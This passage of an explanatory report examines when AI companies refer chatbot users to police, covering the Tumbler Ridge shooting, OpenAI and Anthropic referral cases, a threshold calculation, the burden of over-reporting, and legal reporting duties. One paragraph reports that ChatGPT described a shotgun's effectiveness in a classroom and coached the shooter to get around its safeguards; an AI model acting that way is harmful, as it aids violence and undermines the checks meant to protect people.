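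In June 2025, the software flagged the account and people read it, so a more sensitive detector would not have changed what happened. The disputed step was the decision about the police. The failure to detect the second account mattered because later messages might have shown reviewers whether the danger was growing. A ban without effective follow-up can leave a company knowing less about a dangerous person than it did before.

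In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at finding repeat offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. It had already relaxed its referral criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for a referral. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it under the new rules.

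According to O'Leary, that revision began several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. The account had been banned for some time by then, and a new rule helps with an old case only if someone reviews it again. A team that relaxes its criteria should therefore apply the new ones to cases it has already closed, starting with those on which reviewers disagreed. There would be far fewer of these than new flags, and people have already read them.

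In September 2026, reporting by the American journalist Mark Follman raised a different concern, about what ChatGPT had told the shooter. The Canadian Press (2026) says in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* that, in the exchanges Follman described, ChatGPT vividly explained how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Vennavally-Rao (2026) writes in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the chatbot also taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. Follman quotes its advice to "be clever about it" in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026).

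If the report is accurate, the user was dangerous and the model also misbehaved. Banning or reporting the user would have addressed only the first problem. Someone also needed to send the model's replies to the people who train and test ChatGPT, because another user who asked the same questions could have received the same advice.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that month, alleging that the company flagged the conversations but failed to warn the police. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit also claims that OpenAI never made the safety reforms it promised. Nobody can know whether a police visit in the summer of 2025 would have prevented the attack. An officer might have found weapons or a family asking for help, or might have met a teenager who said it was all fiction.

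### More than 200 referrals, out of an unknown number

OpenAI reported users to the police more than twice a day on average from July to September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 30 October post in which the company gave the total and said the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. The post doesn't include a breakdown by country or type of threat, the number of cases that led to arrests, or a figure for any earlier quarter.

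Without knowing how many cases staff escalated for close investigation, outsiders can't tell whether 200 referrals reflect a cautious policy or a reckless one. Staff would have referred half the cases if they had escalated 400, but only 1 in 200 if they had escalated 40,000. Outsiders would also need to know how many referrals the police considered credible to judge whether the referrals were justified. Judging whether OpenAI still misses people like Van Rootselaar would require the number of real plots discussed on ChatGPT, which nobody has.

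OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals help. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been detained around 20 June, so OpenAI probably made this referral before the quarter in question began.

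The case may have saved a child's life, but nobody has established that yet. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies can matter a great deal because an alarming sentence may be part of a dark story that the chatbot proposed and asked the user to continue, rather than something the user volunteered.

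OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It will include anonymised examples and data on the company's safeguards, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or their outcomes. The most useful addition would be a follow-up on every referral, even if the police often said they couldn't discuss it.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

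News outlets have covered at least two cases from late summer and autumn 2026 in which Anthropic reported a Claude user to the police. In the first, a man told Claude in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights", according to The American Prospect, which cites The San Francisco Standard. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the man wrote this on a Friday afternoon, and that Anthropic notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account.

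The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing its policy. The refusal protects the user's privacy, but it means the police have to act on the company's description of a threat against its own boss. A reviewer in that position clearly has reason to take the threat seriously, but also has a conflict of interest.

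The second case was in Florida. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested the woman, who said she used AI like a diary, at her home. By 30 September she faced a felony charge.

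Neither explanation is absurd, and neither shows whether the threat was real. Both users mentioned a target and a weapon, so the reports would pass even a fairly strict test of credibility. The timing is harder to defend, because if the San Francisco threat was urgent enough for the police, leaving it over a weekend was a serious delay, whether the time was spent waiting for a reviewer or deciding what to do. The Florida messages also arrived on a weekend, one of them before dawn, so an urgent queue needs staff at those times.

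Anthropic also appears to have made such reports in more than two cases. The American Prospect describes them as routine, and quotes the company telling *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. Anthropic's privacy policy says it may share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Brinsa points out that Anthropic publishes no threshold for when a conversation meets that standard.

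### Where to set the threshold

The choice resembles the rule for reading a transcript, except that a mistake now falls mainly on the user. Let q be the chance that the threat is real, B the harm that a report would prevent if it is, and W the harm that a report would do if it isn't. Reporting is worthwhile when

q × B > (1 − q) × W

which means that q must be above W / (B + W).

If reporting a real threat prevents 99 times as much harm as a mistaken report causes, the threshold for reporting is a 1% chance that the threat is real. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 borderline reports would be about someone who was never going to hurt anyone. Supporters of a lower threshold accept this because a murder can't be undone and a wrongful police visit usually does far less damage. They can also argue that people rarely spell out a full plan to a chatbot, and that the police may have other information,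 such as an earlier complaint or a recent gun purchase.

However, B counts only the harm that a report would prevent, not the whole harm of an attack. If the police could stop only one real attack in ten, because the report was vague or the officers had no grounds to act, B would fall from 99 to about 10 and the threshold would rise to about 9%. Better reports can therefore justify a lower threshold, but sending more reports without improving them can raise it.

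W can also be much larger than it first appears. According to Edelson, OpenAI told *The Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. A report can do much more harm than that. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody, which is a grave harm if he turns out to be innocent, and an encounter with armed police can end even worse. People who treat a chatbot as a diary may also stop writing to it, or to anyone, about thoughts they would never act on, though nobody has measured how many would.

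Separating the threshold for human review from the threshold for a referral resolves some of the disagreement. Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for reporting more of the few cases that trained people have read in full and still consider dangerous. It gives little reason to send the police a much larger share of what the software flags, because most of those flags are false alarms. When several reviewers want to call the police and others don't, that split suggests q is well above 1%.

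A company can also take steps short of a referral. OpenAI investigates the most worrying cases more closely using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. This takes time, so it is better suited to a user whose messages have been getting darker for weeks than to one who has just bought a gun.

### What over-reporting does to the recipient

If a company avoids blame by reporting everything, someone else has to sort the reports. Suppose its software flags 3,000 possible threats a day, of which 2% are real. A company reviewer needs ten minutes to read each one, and a police officer needs two hours to trace the person and make enquiries. Suppose also that reviewers confirm 80% of the real threats and 2% of the false ones.

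| Policy | Reports to police each day | Real threats among them | Company hours | Police hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every flag | 3,000 | 60 | almost none | 6,000 |
| Review first | about 107 | 48 | 500 | about 214 |

Sending everything to the police saves the company 500 hours of review but gives the police almost 5,800 more hours of work. The police also receive 12 real threats that reviewers would have dismissed, but if officers have time for only 200 reports a day and pick them at random, they would reach about four of the 60 real threats. If the company reviewed the reports first, officers could look into all 48 real threats that reviewers passed on.

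Reports of child sexual abuse material already have this problem on a large scale. In the United States, these reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Federal law penalises a company that knowingly fails to report such material, but there is no similar penalty for reporting something harmless, so a cautious company will report when in doubt.

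Shelby Grossman and colleagues interviewed police officers and staff at NCMEC and technology companies for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024). Officers said they were overwhelmed by the number of reports and struggled to tell which to investigate first. Two reports can look much the same even though only one would lead to a child who is being abused. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect or the material. Some concerned images that people had shared as jokes or out of outrage, and the company had not marked them as such.

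Skipping human review can also create a legal obstacle. If a company doesn't say that an employee has viewed a file, NCMEC may be unable to open it and the police may need a warrant, which can delay investigators by days. A reviewer can help prevent this delay by spending a few minutes on the file.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of these reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. That is roughly 300 for every referral OpenAI makes to the police about violence. Anthropic sent 15,079 over the same period, about 84% of them from hash-matching and 13% from a classifier that looks for new material. The classifier's reports are more likely to be mistaken, but they are the ones that may reveal a child nobody is looking for.

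These totals don't show how many reports were useful. OpenAI says its staff investigate further when there is evidence of ongoing abuse, and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling. This addresses the officers' complaint because it helps them decide which reports to open first. A referral about violence can help in the same way if it includes the exact words, the surrounding conversation with the model's replies, the times, and the reasons the reviewer might be wrong.

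### Which reports the law requires

Companies decide for themselves whether to make most police referrals. When OpenAI explained why it had not told the police about Van Rootselaar, it cited its own threshold, not a legal one. The main legal duties to report cover narrower matters.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this duty applies to private conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI filed its *Transparency Report 2025* under the Act, but Anthropic says the Act covers only certain features of Claude.ai. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

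California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model, so one user's threat would not normally meet it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for similar incidents. Both states also require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which involves directing them to crisis services rather than reporting them to the police.

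Canada requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. After the Tumbler Ridge conversations became public, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026). A new duty to report threats would need a clear definition of a credible threat. If the law punished only missed threats, companies would have the same reason to over-report that they already have with the CyberTipline.
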